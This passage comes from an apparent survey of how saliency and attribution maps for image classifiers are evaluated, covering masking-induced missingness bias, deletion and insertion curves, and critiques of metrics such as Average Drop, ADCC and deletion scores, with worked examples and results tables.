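Sridhar and colleagues measure the drift by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If p_c is the share of full pictures assigned to class c and q_c the share of masked ones, then

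missingness bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

The score is zero if the share of scans in each class stays the same. If a model classifies half the full scans as healthy but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The score detects a net shift towards one class but can miss other errors. If masking switched ten scans from tumour to healthy and ten from healthy to tumour, the score would be zero because the shares would not change.

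The same researchers argue that the drift is often superficial. Without changing the network, they learned a linear correction to its logits, which reduced the bias and raised accuracy on masked inputs. This suggests that the logits still carried information about the tumour after masking. However, they trained the correction to reproduce the full picture's label even when the random mask had covered the relevant evidence, so it may learn to compensate for missing evidence as well as for the effect of the mask itself.

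A classifier's high confidence does not show that a masked picture is safe to interpret. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a handwritten-digit classifier that classified an image of random noise with 91 per cent confidence. To address this, they multiply the class probability for each masked picture by an estimate of how well the picture fits the training data, so that pictures unlike that data count for less.

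### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Jain and colleagues' 2022 paper made missingness bias a recognised problem by comparing two kinds of network. ResNet-50 is convolutional, so it needs a complete rectangle of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. It can process any number of tokens, so the researchers could leave some out. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping their tokens for ViT-S, a transformer of similar size.

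When half of each picture was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its labels changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ResNet-50 labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The transformer labelled the same three masked versions "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

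They then ran a concealment test on explanations from LIME. For each network, they concealed patches in the order given by four rankings: the network's own, one from a network of the same design trained from a different random start, one from the other kind of network, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four orders changed the label at roughly the same rate, so the test did not distinguish explanations from a random ranking. On the transformer, the network's own ranking changed the label fastest, the ranking from the network of the same design came second, and the other two had little effect.

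The choice of mask colour also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight mask colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. The maps agreed little more than random maps would.

The main comparison changes both the type of network and the way of removing patches, and an additional experiment separates their effects. With blacked-out patches, the transformer was still much less biased than ResNet-50, but more biased than with dropped tokens. Both differences therefore contributed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified and transformers with dropped tokens classified correctly. However, masking can also change a transformer's answer, since the brain-scan model that switched to "healthy" was a transformer.

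Training also affects how well a network copes with masking. Jain and colleagues trained both networks with only random crops and flips. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained on pictures that included grey blocks lost far less accuracy under masking, so the 2022 results do not show a fixed property of convolutional networks.

### Four kinds of mask on breast MRI scans

The September 2026 study by Poolpol and colleagues is the clearest recent evidence that the mask can determine a test's outcome. It uses a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study covers seven kinds of attribution map and 116 test cases. For the five kinds that explain a particular class, it compares four ways of hiding patches. Two replace a patch with a fixed extreme value, called black in one and white in the other. The third uses the darkest value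 in the same scan, and the fourth, attention masking, removes the patch from the transformer's calculations.

The table gives the area under the curve of the model's confidence as patches disappear, from most to least important, so lower is better. GMAR's two versions score the same here. GMAR, Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout all combine gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

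| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Under black masks, the methods score between 0.346 and 0.358, and random order scores 0.355. Someone who ran only this test would conclude that none of the maps was better than chance. On the same model and scans, attention masking increases Grad-CAM's lead over random order from 0.008 to 0.176.

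The researchers rescaled the scans to a typical intensity of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set "black" to −10, far below anything in the test set. When the mask instead uses the darkest value in each scan, which the model has encountered, Grad-CAM beats random order by 0.153. The problem therefore seems to come from the extreme value rather than from darkness. Distance from the normal range is not the whole explanation, though, because white, at +10, is just as extreme but leaves a gap of 0.077 between Grad-CAM and random order.

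A few black patches may make this model give the same three probabilities for every scan. All the scores in the black column are close to one third. The study averages the results for each class separately and then averages the three, so identical probabilities for every scan would give a score of about one third, because the probabilities add up to one.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the mask. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 under the black mask, Grad-CAM leads by 0.004 and 0.010 under the next two, and they tie under attention masking. Their confidence intervals overlap in every case. The evidence is much stronger that the mask changes the gap between good maps and random order. A test needs such a gap to rank explanations, though a wide gap does not prove that the test measures faithfulness.

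The paper's score of 0.412 for GMAR under attention masking is unreliable. A second table for the same kind of masking gives GMAR's two versions 0.445 and 0.447, while every other method has the same score in both tables. The 0.412 matches Grad-SAM's score, so it may be a copying error. GMAR beats random order either way, but by a smaller margin if the second table is right.

The model was right on only 57 per cent of the test cases. The researchers correctly reply that a faithful explanation should describe a weak model as well as a strong one. But masks may affect a model with low confidence differently from one that is usually confident and correct. The study also tested only one task and one architecture, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

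### The model's real behaviour

A defender of black masks can answer that if a black patch changes the model's output, the change is real behaviour, whether or not such pictures appeared in the training data. Llorente and colleagues make a related objection to retraining a model on masked pictures. They argue that the retrained model no longer shows how the original behaves when something covers part of its input.

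This reply is right about one question, namely what the model will do when part of a picture is blank. That question matters because a hospital may black out patients' names on its scans, or dirt may cover part of a camera lens. The tester should then use the kind of mask that will occur in practice and report any artefact as a finding.

However, an attribution map is meant to show which content the model used in the intact picture. The brain-scan model does output "healthy" when black patches surround a visible tumour, and its users ought to know that. But this does not show that the tissue under those patches was the reason it output "tumour" for the full scan.

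## What do deletion and insertion curves add?

A tester who masks a single region has to decide how much of the picture to hide, and gets only one result. To draw a deletion or insertion curve, the tester changes the picture in many small steps, following the attribution map's order of importance, and records the class score after each step. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the two curves the form that many later papers use. They wanted a test that needs no human judges, because a map that correctly includes the road a classifier relied on would be penalised when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

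### The procedure

Deletion starts from the intact picture.

1. Rank all pixels by their importance in the map.
2. Run the model and record the class score.
3. Set the next N pixels in the ranking to a constant value, such as zero.
4. Run the model again and record the score of the same class, even if another class now leads.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing of the picture remains.
6. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

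Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, N at a time, with the most important first. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion, so a smaller area under the curve is better for deletion and a larger area is better for insertion.

Danese and colleagues use steps of 502 pixels, or 1 per cent of a standard picture, which gives 101 points per curve. Each curve therefore requires about a hundred runs of the model, while a concealment test requires two.

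The idea is older than the RISE paper. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, destroyed a picture region by region, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area over the resulting curve:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × ⟨ Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

Here f is the class score, x⁽⁰⁾ the intact picture, x⁽ᵏ⁾ the picture after k regions are removed, L the total number of regions removed, and ⟨ ⟩ an average over all pictures. The formula averages the drop in score, so a higher value is better.

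Samek and colleagues filled each region of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, reasoning that a region is relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7 per cent of the picture, because they cared about the top of the ranking, not the order of irrelevant pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues continue until the whole picture has changed, so the order of the least important pixels also affects the result.

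Samek and colleagues also plotted every method relative to concealing regions in random order. On one scene dataset, simple gradient maps did worse than random order. The RISE paper's comparison doesn't include a random baseline.

### An example with four patches

Suppose a model has two classes, husky and malamute, and a picture of a husky consists of four patches: muzzle, ears, coat and snow. Map A ranks them in that order and map B ranks them in reverse. These are the husky scores as the patches disappear:

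| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.265 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.515 |

Each patch is a quarter of the picture, so joining the points with straight lines gives an area under map A's curve of 0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.02/2) = 0.265.

With two classes, the label changes when the husky score falls below 0.5. A tester who hides the top three patches sees the label change for both maps. Map B passes even though hiding the muzzle alone changes the label and map B ranks the muzzle last. Hiding one or two patches would have separated the maps, but the tester can't know the right number in advance. The deletion curve covers every number of hidden patches, and map A clearly does better on the area under the curve.

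The curve also keeps information that a yes-or-no result discards. With three patches gone, the scores are 0.05 and 0.15, but the label is the same. The curve can also reflect the order in which a map ranks the patches. If map A ranked the ears above the muzzle, hiding its top two patches together would give the same result, but the curve could differ at its first step.

Insertion tests whether the highlighted patches are sufficient for the label. If the tester uses the same replacement value for both curves, this example needs no further runs, because restoring patches in map A's order produces the same pictures in reverse order as deleting them in map B's order. Map A's insertion scores are 0.02, 0.15, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90, with an area of 0.515, and map B's insertion area is 0.265. The muzzle is necessary for the husky label but not sufficient, since it scores only 0.15 alone. The muzzle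 and ears together are sufficient.

The two curves together can also reveal redundant evidence. In the earlier toy classifier with two dogs, either of which was enough for the label, a correct map ranks both dogs first. The insertion score jumps when the first dog appears, but the deletion score stays high until the second dog is removed. A tester who had only the deletion curve would count this late fall against the map.

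*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives map A 0.25 and map B −0.25. The single figure is convenient for ranking methods, but it does not show this kind of disagreement between the curves.

### Why insertion starts from a blur

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different replacement value for each curve. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image. If pixels are restored onto a flat colour instead and happen to form an oval, the classifier may confidently label the picture "balloon". A blurred copy contains little fine detail, and a restored region has no sharp outline against it. Starting from a blur also raised the insertion scores of every method they tried.

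They used a constant colour for deletion because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which can often infer what is there from the surroundings and the coarse colours that survive the blur. Their stated aim was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This is odd for a test of faithfulness, because a replacement may fool the classifier quickly either by removing the most evidence or by adding the most misleading evidence.

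Other researchers choose differently. For instance, Englebert and colleagues use blurred replacements for both curves. Scores in two papers may therefore differ even when the network, the pictures and the maps are the same.

With either choice, the mask can still distort the score, as it can in a single concealment test. This can happen at every point on a deletion curve except the first, because all the others come from altered pictures. On a curve with 101 evenly spaced points, 50 of the pictures have more than half their pixels missing, so much of the area under the curve depends on inputs that don't look like photographs.

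The two curves can disagree badly as a result. Petsiuk and colleagues' mapping method, also called RISE, covers a picture with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the classifier gives the masked picture. In Danese and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods on VGG16, RISE had the best insertion score, 0.675, but its deletion score of 0.115 was worse than the random map's 0.090.

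Englebert and colleagues warn that both procedures probably create pictures unlike natural ones, and they conclude that visual inspection remains the gold standard for comparing maps. The warning is sound, but inspection only shows whether a map looks plausible. Their appendix describes a fracture detector that relied on the plaster cast, so a faithful map would highlight the cast and look wrong. A later section discusses the more direct remedy, which is to remove evidence in a less disruptive way.

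### Equal areas and lost magnitudes

Two different curves can have the same area. If one map's deletion scores are 0.90, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.02, concealing the top patch changes the label and concealing the next two has no effect. If another map's scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.28, 0.02 and 0.02, concealing the top patch has no effect, but concealing the second has a large effect. Both areas are 0.415. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the area alone, so a paper should also show the average curve or the scores at a few fixed sizes.

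Both procedures use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so two maps with the same ranking have identical deletion and insertion curves. One map might give the muzzle 97 per cent of the total importance and the ears, coat and snow 1.5, 1 and 0.5 per cent, while another might give the same four patches 28, 26, 24 and 22 per cent. On a coloured overlay, the first seems to show that the muzzle determined the label and the second that the whole picture did.

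Danese and colleagues show the effect on photographs of industrial parts with marked defects. When they changed the values in their maps but kept the pixels in the same order, the share of positive importance inside the box around the defect fell from 0.895 to 0.865. A deletion score would have stayed the same because it depends only on the order of the pixels.

μFidelity, an alternative that Danese and colleagues report alongside the curves, does take account of the importance values. It hides random sets of patches and measures the rank correlation between each set's total importance and the resulting fall in the class score. Like the curves, it relies on masked pictures.

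### Comparing different models

The areas also depend on the model. The RISE paper reports these averages on ImageNet, where "sliding window" is the moving-patch method that Zeiler and Fergus used:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |
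| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

RISE does best in each column. Petsiuk and colleagues say the values are better for ResNet-50, which they find natural because it is the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four methods score worse on ResNet-50 for deletion, where lower is better. A likelier explanation is that ResNet-50 gives the class a higher probability along most of both curves, which raises both areas regardless of the quality of the maps.

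Samek and colleagues observed a related effect while training a network on CIFAR-10. The AOPC of its maps rose and fell roughly with its accuracy, so the score reflects the network as well as the method that explains it. The score also depends on the images. The advantage over random order was smaller for cluttered scenes than for ImageNet photographs, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

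Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, had to deal with this problem because they were comparing their own network, built so that the contributions of the patches add up to the class score, with other networks. They point out that curves are not directly comparable if the models differ in calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match the frequency with which it is right. Their remedy is to rescale the average curve s by its own highest and lowest values before computing the area:

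normalised score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Normalisation removes differences in scale between models. If a second model's probabilities were exactly half the husky model's at every step, map A's deletion area would be 0.133 instead of 0.265, which looks like an improvement. After normalisation, both areas are 0.278.

But calibration usually changes the curve's shape as well as its scale. Suppose a third model is identical to the husky model except that both its logits are twice as large. It labels every picture as the husky model does, but with more extreme probabilities. Map A's deletion scores become 0.99, 0.31, 0.03, 0.00 and 0.00, and the area is 0.209. Normalisation raises this only to 0.211, still well below 0.278, although the two models make the same decisions for the same reasons. Comparing methods on one model is safer, and testing a random order on each model at least shows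 how much of a score comes from the model and the mask.

### Evidence smaller than one step

A curve with steps of 1 per cent works poorly on very large pictures. A pathology crop 8,192 pixels square has 67 million pixels, so each step removes about 671,000 of them. A suspicious patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers 0.006 per cent of the crop. If the map places the patch anywhere in the top 1 per cent, the first step removes it, whether it ranked first or behind half a million irrelevant pixels.

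Danese and colleagues use a logarithmic version for such pictures. They replace a growing fraction of the pixels with grey, from 2⁻¹⁸ of the image to all of it. On the crop above, the smallest fraction is 256 pixels. They rescale the class score so that the intact picture scores 1 and the fully grey one scores 0, and compute the area under the curve with the logarithm of the fraction on the horizontal axis.

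We can calculate the gain in an idealised case where the score stays at 1 until the patch is completely removed, then drops to 0. The patch occupies 2⁻¹⁴ of the crop. If the map ranks it first, the score drops after 4 of the 18 doublings, and the area is about 0.22. If the map ranks it last within the top 2⁻⁷ of the crop (0.8 per cent), the score drops after 11 doublings, and the area is about 0.61. A curve with 1 per cent steps would give both maps the same area.

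On the photographs of industrial parts, a random map scored 0.927, Danese and colleagues' method scored 0.737, and LIME scored 1.130. LIME's average is above 1, which means that hiding the pixels it ranked highest tended to raise the defect score above its original value.

Half of the logarithmic axis covers less than 0.2 per cent of the picture, so the score depends heavily on the very top of the ranking. This suits a tiny defect but not evidence that spreads across a whole object. A method may also score better simply because it uses the same grey fill as the test. When Danese and colleagues made their maps by masking with constant grey instead of local average colours, the logarithmic deletion score improved by 0.042 on one set of industrial photographs, although the maps located the defects less well.

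### Text in place of a class score

The same procedure works for any model whose output a tester can reduce to one number. Object detectors predict boxes as well as classes, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) makes its maps using the similarity between the original detection and the closest one in the masked picture. Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer, have no fixed list of classes, so two studies from 2026 replace the class score with the likelihood of a text.

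Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, tested an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They kept the model's original answer and measured its average log-likelihood L as they removed pixels from the picture or restored them to a blank canvas. They then rescaled it:

score = 100 × (L(altered) − L(blank)) / (L(original) − L(blank))

One paper reports the scores with 5, 15 and 30 per cent of the pixels changed, instead of the area under each curve. On photographs from a captioning dataset, its maps had the lowest deletion score at all three percentages. For insertion, the best method varied with the percentage, which a single area would not have shown: the paper's own method was best at 5 per cent, TAM at 15 and ATTN-LRP at 30.

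On a second dataset, all seven methods had negative insertion scores at 5 per cent, from −2.7 to −11.8. The model gave its own answer a lower probability when shown the supposedly most important fragments than when shown only the blank canvas. The canvas may be responsible, since it leaves isolated fragments on a flat background, which Petsiuk and colleagues had tried to avoid with the blur.

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, use perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text unlikely. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

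perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(tokenₜ))

Bousselham and colleagues replace the top-ranked pixels with the dataset's mean colour and divide the new perplexity by the original. They then compute the area under the curve of this ratio from 0 to 90 per cent of pixels removed. Hiding real evidence should raise perplexity, so a higher area is better, unlike in ordinary deletion. The scale varies greatly between models. On ImageNet, the best method scored 2.31 on one model and 18.10 on another, so they advise readers to look at relative improvements.

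If removing pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. On a question-answering dataset, the eight methods tested on the model LLaVA-1.5 scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Hiding up to nine-tenths of the picture therefore barely changed the average result, and the test could hardly distinguish good maps from bad ones. With another model, Florence-2, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.85 on ImageNet, so removing the pixels marked as important tended to make the reference answer more likely.

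One possible reason is that Bousselham and colleagues measure the likelihood of the correct answer rather than the model's answer. When the model is wrong, a faithful map highlights the evidence that led to the wrong answer. Hiding that evidence may make the correct answer more likely, which lowers the map's score. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the likelihood of the model's own answer.

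Both measures also average over words that hardly depend on the picture. In "The young woman is wearing a floral dress", an example from Bousselham and colleagues, the model needs the picture to predict "floral" but can largely predict "is" from the words before it. Hiding the dress may make "floral" much less likely but change the sentence's average only slightly.

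## Can a poor explanation still score well?

Some maps are poor by construction. For example, a map that gives every pixel the same importance, whatever the model and the picture, explains nothing. If such a map scores well, the score is measuring something other than faithfulness.

### A map that highlights everything

Average Drop is the clearest case. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, introduced it to compare their refinement of Grad-CAM with the original. They multiply the picture by the map, pixel by pixel, so that pixels with importance 1 stay as they are and pixels with importance 0 disappear. If Y is the model's confidence in the class on the full picture and O its confidence on the multiplied one, then over N pictures

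Average Drop = (100 / N) × Σ max(0, Y − O) / Y

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50 per cent, and lower is better. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ scored 36.84 and Grad-CAM 46.56.

Average Drop is a sufficiency test that doesn't limit how much of the image the map may show. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) exploited this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with a map they called Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the top-left corner. On VGG-16 its Average Drop was 0.15, far better than the 26.13 of Score-CAM, the best real method, and the 66.42 of Grad-CAM. Fake-CAM did worse than the real methods on deletion, where the area under its curve was 32.87 per cent and theirs ranged from 8.82 to 11.59. But its insertion area of 35.70 was well above Grad-CAM's 19.56, even though nearly all its pixels tie and the order in which they are inserted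 therefore depends on how the software breaks ties.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a replacement, ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is in effect the map's average value, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency is the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between the map and a second map that the same method makes from the multiplied picture. With all three as fractions, ADCC is their harmonic mean:

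ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

A harmonic mean is close to zero if any one of its terms is, so Fake-CAM's ADCC is almost nil.

A poor map can still easily score well on ADCC. Suppose a map gives nearly every pixel the value 0.5, whatever the picture. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If the model still recognises the picture at half strength, the map's Average Drop is close to 0. Its ADCC is then 3 / (1 + 2 + 1), or 0.75, which is higher than Grad-CAM's 0.54 on VGG-16.

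Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, ran this test in May 2026 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, two of them convolutional networks from the 2010s and two more recent designs. They tried three trivial maps: random values, 0.5 almost everywhere, and 1 almost everywhere. The half-strength map did about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. (Their paper prints O instead of Y in the denominator of Average Drop. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would then count as 100 per cent, and larger falls would make one term of ADCC negative, so this is probably a misprint.)

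All three trivial maps scored badly on ROAD. This test removes a map's least important pixels and, separately, its most important ones, filling the gaps from their surroundings. It does this for four fractions of the picture, from 20 to 80 per cent, and the score is the average difference in class probability between the two removals. A constant or random map has no meaningful order, so both removals change the class probability by similar amounts and the score is near zero.

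Domeniconi and colleagues then replaced 1 − Average Drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula and called the result ARCC. If the half-strength map had a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 50), or about 0.06.

Researchers have been slow to act on these warnings. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) repeats the warning about Fake-CAM, but two of its three main measures are ADCC and the share of pictures on which the map raises the model's confidence. Fake-CAM also beats the real methods on the latter measure. In *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues dropped both that measure and Average Drop because of a published critique.

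### Shapes on a crowded background

A score should at least rate trivial maps low. Domeniconi and colleagues wanted to find out which scores also separate good maps from mediocre ones, so they built a dataset where they knew the location of the evidence. Each picture shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position vary at random, and all six classes use the same backgrounds, so the background does not help identify the class. The networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on backgrounds that were not in the training data.

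The researchers made maps with ten methods and used cosine similarity to measure how closely each map matched the pixels of the shape, with 1 being a perfect match. They then checked which scores rose and fell with that match. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. On FunnyBirds, the artificial birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD had similar correlations, and Average Drop again had the lowest.

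The case against Average Drop is strong, but the case for ARCC over ROAD is weaker, because knowing that the background is irrelevant does not tell us which part of the shape the network used. The network might recognise a triangle from one corner. A map that correctly highlighted only that corner, say a quarter of the shape, would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the full shape, while a map that covered the whole shape and an equal area of irrelevant background would have 0.71. The dataset also deliberately includes very small shapes, which favours scores that penalise large maps, as ARCC does.

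ARCC can detect changes to a map that ROAD cannot. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which makes the faint areas nearly as bright as the strong ones. ROAD stayed at 0.71 because the order of the pixels was the same, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. But the lower score is justified only if the model's evidence was concentrated in a small area. If the model uses the whole scene, ARCC's penalty for complexity lowers the score of a faithful map.

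### SHAPE

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) claim that maps from their method, SHAPE, can beat established methods on the deletion and insertion curves even though the maps explain nothing to a human reader.

1. Make 6,000 random grids of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with probability 0.1, and enlarge them smoothly into masks the size of the picture.
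2. Multiply the picture by each mask and record how far the class score changes from its value on the full picture.
3. Give each pixel the average change over the masks that hid it.

The average mask leaves only about five of the 49 cells visible. These are the mean areas on a random sample of ImageNet pictures, with higher better for insertion and lower better for deletion:

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, VGG16 |
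|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.731 | 0.104 | 0.088 | 0.101 |
| RISE | 0.769 | 0.788 | 0.755 | 0.091 | 0.150 | 0.099 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.642 | 0.209 | 0.166 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.614 | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.118 |

SHAPE beats both versions of Grad-CAM in every column. It is also clearly ahead of RISE on ResNet-101, but RISE does better in both columns for VGG16 and on deletion for ResNet-50.

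Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the curves are unreliable, because most SHAPE maps are blotches that people cannot interpret. On a photograph of a great white shark, the map highlights regions away from the shark, yet both of its curves are much better than those of the other methods. This shows only that the maps lack plausibility. They could still be faithful, because the network may well use the water around the shark, as the COVID-19 classifiers used the markers on the X-rays. The paper itself describes the maps as faithful to the model. It calls for scores that match human opinion, but those would test plausibility instead of faithfulness.

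SHAPE is also less of a departure from RISE than it seems. Chowdhury and colleagues present the two as opposites, since RISE averages the class score over masks that show a pixel (sufficiency) and SHAPE averages the change over masks that hide it (necessity). But let p be the probability that a mask shows a given pixel, R the average class score when it does and H the average when it does not. The average over all masks, A = pR + (1 − p)H, is the same for every pixel. If f is the score on the full picture and the change keeps its sign, SHAPE's value for the pixel is

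f − H = f − A/(1 − p) + R × p/(1 − p)

Only R differs from pixel to pixel, so with the same masks SHAPE and RISE rank the pixels in the same order, and the curves depend only on that order. The match is exact only with unlimited masks. With 6,000, the masks hide some pixels more often than others by chance, and this noise may be one cause of the blotches. Any gap between the two methods in the table that is too large for this noise to explain must come from their mask settings. If SHAPE's good scores are a reason to distrust the curves, RISE's good scores are too.

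A better reason for doubt is that SHAPE's maps and the deletion test may share the same masking artefacts. SHAPE measures importance on pictures that are about nine-tenths black, and the deletion test also blacks out pixels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found on handwritten digits that a test favoured explanations that handled missing pixels the same way it did, whether by filling them with zeros or by another method. Scoring SHAPE with another replacement value, or on a network whose evidence the tester already knows, would be a better check of its faithfulness than looking at the maps.

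An explanation that people find easy to read can still misidentify where the evidence came from. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined vision transformers that explain a label by attributing evidence to recognisable parts, such as a bird's head. When they covered a part with the mean colour, existing models still attributed 75 to 95 per cent of the original evidence to it. These transformers mix information from all patches, so the evidence attributed to the head comes largely from elsewhere in the image.

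### Optimising the order for the score

A deletion curve depends only on the order of removal, so one can search for the order with the best score without using an explanation method. In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) did this with a procedure called TRACE. They divided each picture into 49 patches, which have about 6 × 10⁶² possible orders. Finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on every case. TRACE therefore starts from one order and repeatedly swaps two patches, keeping the swaps that improve the score and occasionally one that does not, to avoid getting stuck. With only 16 patches, they could compute a limit that no order can beat, and TRACE came very close to it.

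TRACE was compared with eight other explanation methods on six networks. Each method's score was the gap between the results of removing the least important patches first and removing the most important first. With black patches, TRACE scored 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as the best of the eight, depending on the network. When patches were removed in TRACE's order, least important first, the class score often rose above its original value.

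The existence of a better order does not in itself count against the score, since a perfect measure of faithfulness would give its best score to the most faithful order. Wang and Wang lean towards this reading and call TRACE's results "principled explanations", because they show exactly how removal changes the prediction. But the score deserves that trust only if its best-scoring orders are faithful, and for ordinary deletion they appear not to be. Wang and Wang took orders optimised for removing the most important patches first and ran them backwards. The class score again fell quickly, so the patches ranked least important did matter, and the search had instead found a quick way to disrupt the image. Orders optimised for removing the least important patches first did pass this reverse check.

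Wang and Wang therefore recommend measuring the gap between removing the most important patches first and removing the least important first. If only one order is used, they recommend starting with the least important. They also recommend large patches over single pixels. With the same replacement value, removing the least important patches first is insertion in reverse, so their advice amounts to trusting insertion over deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), by contrast, prefers deletion, on which its own method does best, and notes that RISE does best on insertion. In its tests on MobileNetV2, making the grid of the map finer improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340.

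The replacement value can change how methods rank. In Wang and Wang's results for AlexNet, an older network, a change from black to the mean colour moved RISE from fifth place among the eight methods to first, and moved the previous leader to fifth. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) likewise found, on more than 2,000 ImageNet pictures, that the deletion ranking of over 15 methods depended heavily on the replacement value. Wang and Wang go too far in concluding that the value hardly matters with large patches. They base this on TRACE's similar scores on ResNet-18 with black (31.7), the mean colour (32.5) and a blur (33.8). But they optimised a new order for each value, so the scores show that a good order exists in each case, not that it is the same order.

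### When the scores disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were early to ask whether such scores are consistent, and borrowed their tools from psychological testing. They treated each explanation method as a test that the network takes and each picture as a rater. Krippendorff's alpha then measures how far the raters agree on the ranking of the methods:

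α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Tomsett and colleagues applied this measure to four methods and a plain edge detector, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They found that scores could be unreliable for individual maps, that they depended on the value used to replace the concealed pixels, and that different scores did not measure the same thing. A method that scores best on average may therefore give a worse map than another method for a particular picture.

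Agreement between pictures, and therefore alpha, can also be low when the score is sound. If one method is better on cluttered scenes and another on close-ups, even a perfect score would rank them differently from picture to picture. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) aims to raise alpha by changing how the network is trained, but the benchmark results then apply to the retrained network rather than the original.

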